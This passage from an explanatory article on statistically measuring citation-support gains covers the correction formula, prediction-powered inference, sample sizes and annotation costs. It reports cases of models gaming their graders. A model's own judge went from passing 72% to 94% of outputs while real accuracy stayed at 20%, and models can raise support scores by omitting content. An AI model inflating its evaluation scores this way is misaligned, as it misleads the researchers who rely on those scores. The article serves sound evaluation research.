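With λ = 0 the checker has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the original method. In the example above, λ = 0.5 gives 83 + 0.5 × (75 − 74) = 83.5%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, so researchers can choose the value that makes it most precise.

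The table applies these methods to the trained system in the best-of-four example. It shows the standard error, in points, with 500 labelled sentences, unlimited automatic verdicts and an independent held-out checker.

| Method | With the training checker | With the held-out checker |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Correction formula, with t and f measured again | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
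| Prediction-powered, best λ | 1.5 | 1.4 |

In this example, the correction formula gives a less precise score than the human labels it relies on. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between answers. On an easier benchmark, though, a good judge made the corrected score more precise than human labels alone. Extra labels on disagreements help most here, lowering the standard error to 1.2 points.

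Lee and colleagues still prefer the correction formula because it works even when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled answers and the answers being tested, as long as t and f stay the same. Prediction-powered inference is biased in that case. This is a reason to use the correction formula if a team has to reuse old labels. However, a team should expect citation training to change t and f. If it can label new random samples of answers from both models, the prediction-powered estimate is safer.

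### How many sentences people need to read

Let q₀ and q₁ be the real support before and after training. For independent sentences, the number needed from each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [q₀(1 − q₀) + q₁(1 − q₁)] / (q₁ − q₀)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. Researchers need about 1,470 sentences per model to tell 60% support from 65%, and about 350 to tell 60% from 70%.

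Sentences from one answer are not independent, since they draw on the same passages and often fail together. If each answer contributes m sentences and any two of them have correlation r, the required number of sentences grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With five sentences per answer and r = 0.2, the factor is 1.8.

Giving both models the same questions reduces the number again, because a question with poor search results lowers support for both and much of that effect cancels in the comparison. Let c be the correlation between a sentence from one model and a sentence from the other on the same question. Write v₀ = q₀(1 − q₀) and v₁ = q₁(1 − q₁). The number of questions needed is then

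(1.96 + 0.84)² · { (v₀ + v₁)·[1 + (m − 1)r]/m − 2c·√(v₀v₁) } / (q₁ − q₀)²

The table uses c = 0.1. Both correlations are assumptions, and a team should estimate its own from a pilot sample.

| Design | Sentences per model, 60% against 65% | Sentences per model, 60% against 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sentences | 1,470 | 350 |
| Five sentences per answer, different questions | 2,640 | 640 |
| Five sentences per answer, same questions | 1,910 | 460 |

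The third design needs about 380 questions to detect a five-point gain. Each of ALCE's question sets has 1,000 questions, so one set would be enough for this design but not for the first, which takes one sentence from each of 1,470 answers.

An accurate held-out checker would reduce these numbers. If it keeps t = 0.85 and f = 0.20, the best prediction-powered estimate needs about 860 independent sentences per model instead of 1,470. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives general formulas and software for such calculations, and warns that researchers who treat automatic labels like human labels will plan samples that are too small.

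To find out whether the training checker overstated the gain, a team can compare the checker's verdict with the annotators' label on each sentence. If the two disagree on 15% of sentences, as TRUE and the annotators did on ALCE, about 940 independent sentences per model are enough to detect a five-point overstatement. The earlier studies that inspected 30 answers had far fewer sentences than this.

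The cost is modest compared with labelling all the training data. The third design requires 3,820 judgments across the two models. It would cost about 2,500 dollars if two annotators each made every judgment, took one minute per judgment and earned 20 dollars an hour. Long or technical sources could easily take five minutes per judgment, which would raise the cost to nearly 13,000 dollars. Measuring citation precision would cost more, because annotators have to judge each citation separately.

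### Partial support, shared blind spots and shorter answers

Disagreement over partial support can affect the result more than sampling error does. In the 12,681 pairs from the 2023 search-engine audit, annotators found full support in 52% and at least partial support in 64%. That 12-point difference is larger than many published gains. Language models also have trouble judging partial support. When the six models that Leung and colleagues used for labelling disagreed, at least one had given a partial score in 29% of cases. Annotators should record full, partial and no support separately, so that researchers can report the gain under both definitions.

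Having two annotators label each sentence, with a third to settle disagreements, would reduce careless errors. If annotators mislabel 5% of sentences at random in each direction, a real gain of 5 points will be measured as 4.5, and detecting it will take about a quarter more sentences. It is worse if annotators misread the instructions in the same way, because extra annotators would repeat the mistake.

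A panel of language models is a poor substitute for these labels. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhou in which a model's own judge passed 72% of the model's outputs at first and 94% later, while the share that matched hidden correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong outputs, as did a strict panel of three judges. A team relying on such a panel could have mistaken much of the rise for real improvement.

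A model can raise its share of supported sentences by leaving things out, so researchers should also report the total number of sentences, the number supported, the length of the cited text and how fully the answer covers the question. They should say whether they calculate the share across all sentences pooled together or average each answer's share.

### Independent checks in practice

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used different judges for training and scoring in *MedAD-R1*, specifically to avoid circular evaluation. Their model writes out its reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions about medical images. During reinforcement learning, MedGemma-4B judged whether the reasoning fitted the image and supported the answer. A panel of three other models then scored the results. The panel read the reasoning, without seeing the image or the model's answer, and inferred which option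 it supported.

The inferred option matched the model's answer in 94.4% of cases before reinforcement learning and 97.3% after it. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and the required format, the figure was 93.7%, so the reward from MedGemma-4B probably made the reasoning more consistent. But reasoning can describe a lesion that isn't in the image and still lead logically to the answer "abnormal", so the panel also rated the reasoning with the image in view.

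Two of the three judges come from the Qwen and InternVL families, which also supplied the models that Zhang and colleagues trained, so the judges are not fully independent of those models. A constant bias toward related models would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but a bias that grew with training would inflate the measured gain.

The human checks are also limited because they covered only outputs from the model before reinforcement learning, as in the CaRR study. Annotators labelled 3,000 of these outputs. The team used 2,000 to improve MedGemma-4B's instructions and 1,000 to test it, and agreement on the test set was 96.3%.

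An October 2026 audit by Chen and colleagues covers 90 studies that describe their own AI systems as improving themselves over repeated rounds. It found that 54 of them (60%) tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in selection. However, an AI assistant did most of the classification and seems to have overcounted. In a random sample of 22 studies that people also classified, the share was 45%.

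Testing a system on new tasks doesn't make the grader independent. Of the 25 studies with open-ended or mixed tasks, only one relied on human raters alone for its final evaluation. Four relied on a language-model judge, 15 combined several kinds of grader, and five had no evaluation beyond the development tasks. Chen and colleagues did not record whether the graders' errors were independent of those in the development signal, so the share of fully independent checks is probably below the 60% figure. They recommend that authors report how well a judge agrees with experts or another reference on outputs produced after optimization.

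Only 20 of the 90 studies evaluated two or more complete reruns of their method. Citation studies need reruns too, because the sample sizes above apply to one trained model. A second training run with the same checker could produce a different real gain, and labelling more sentences from the first run would not show the difference.
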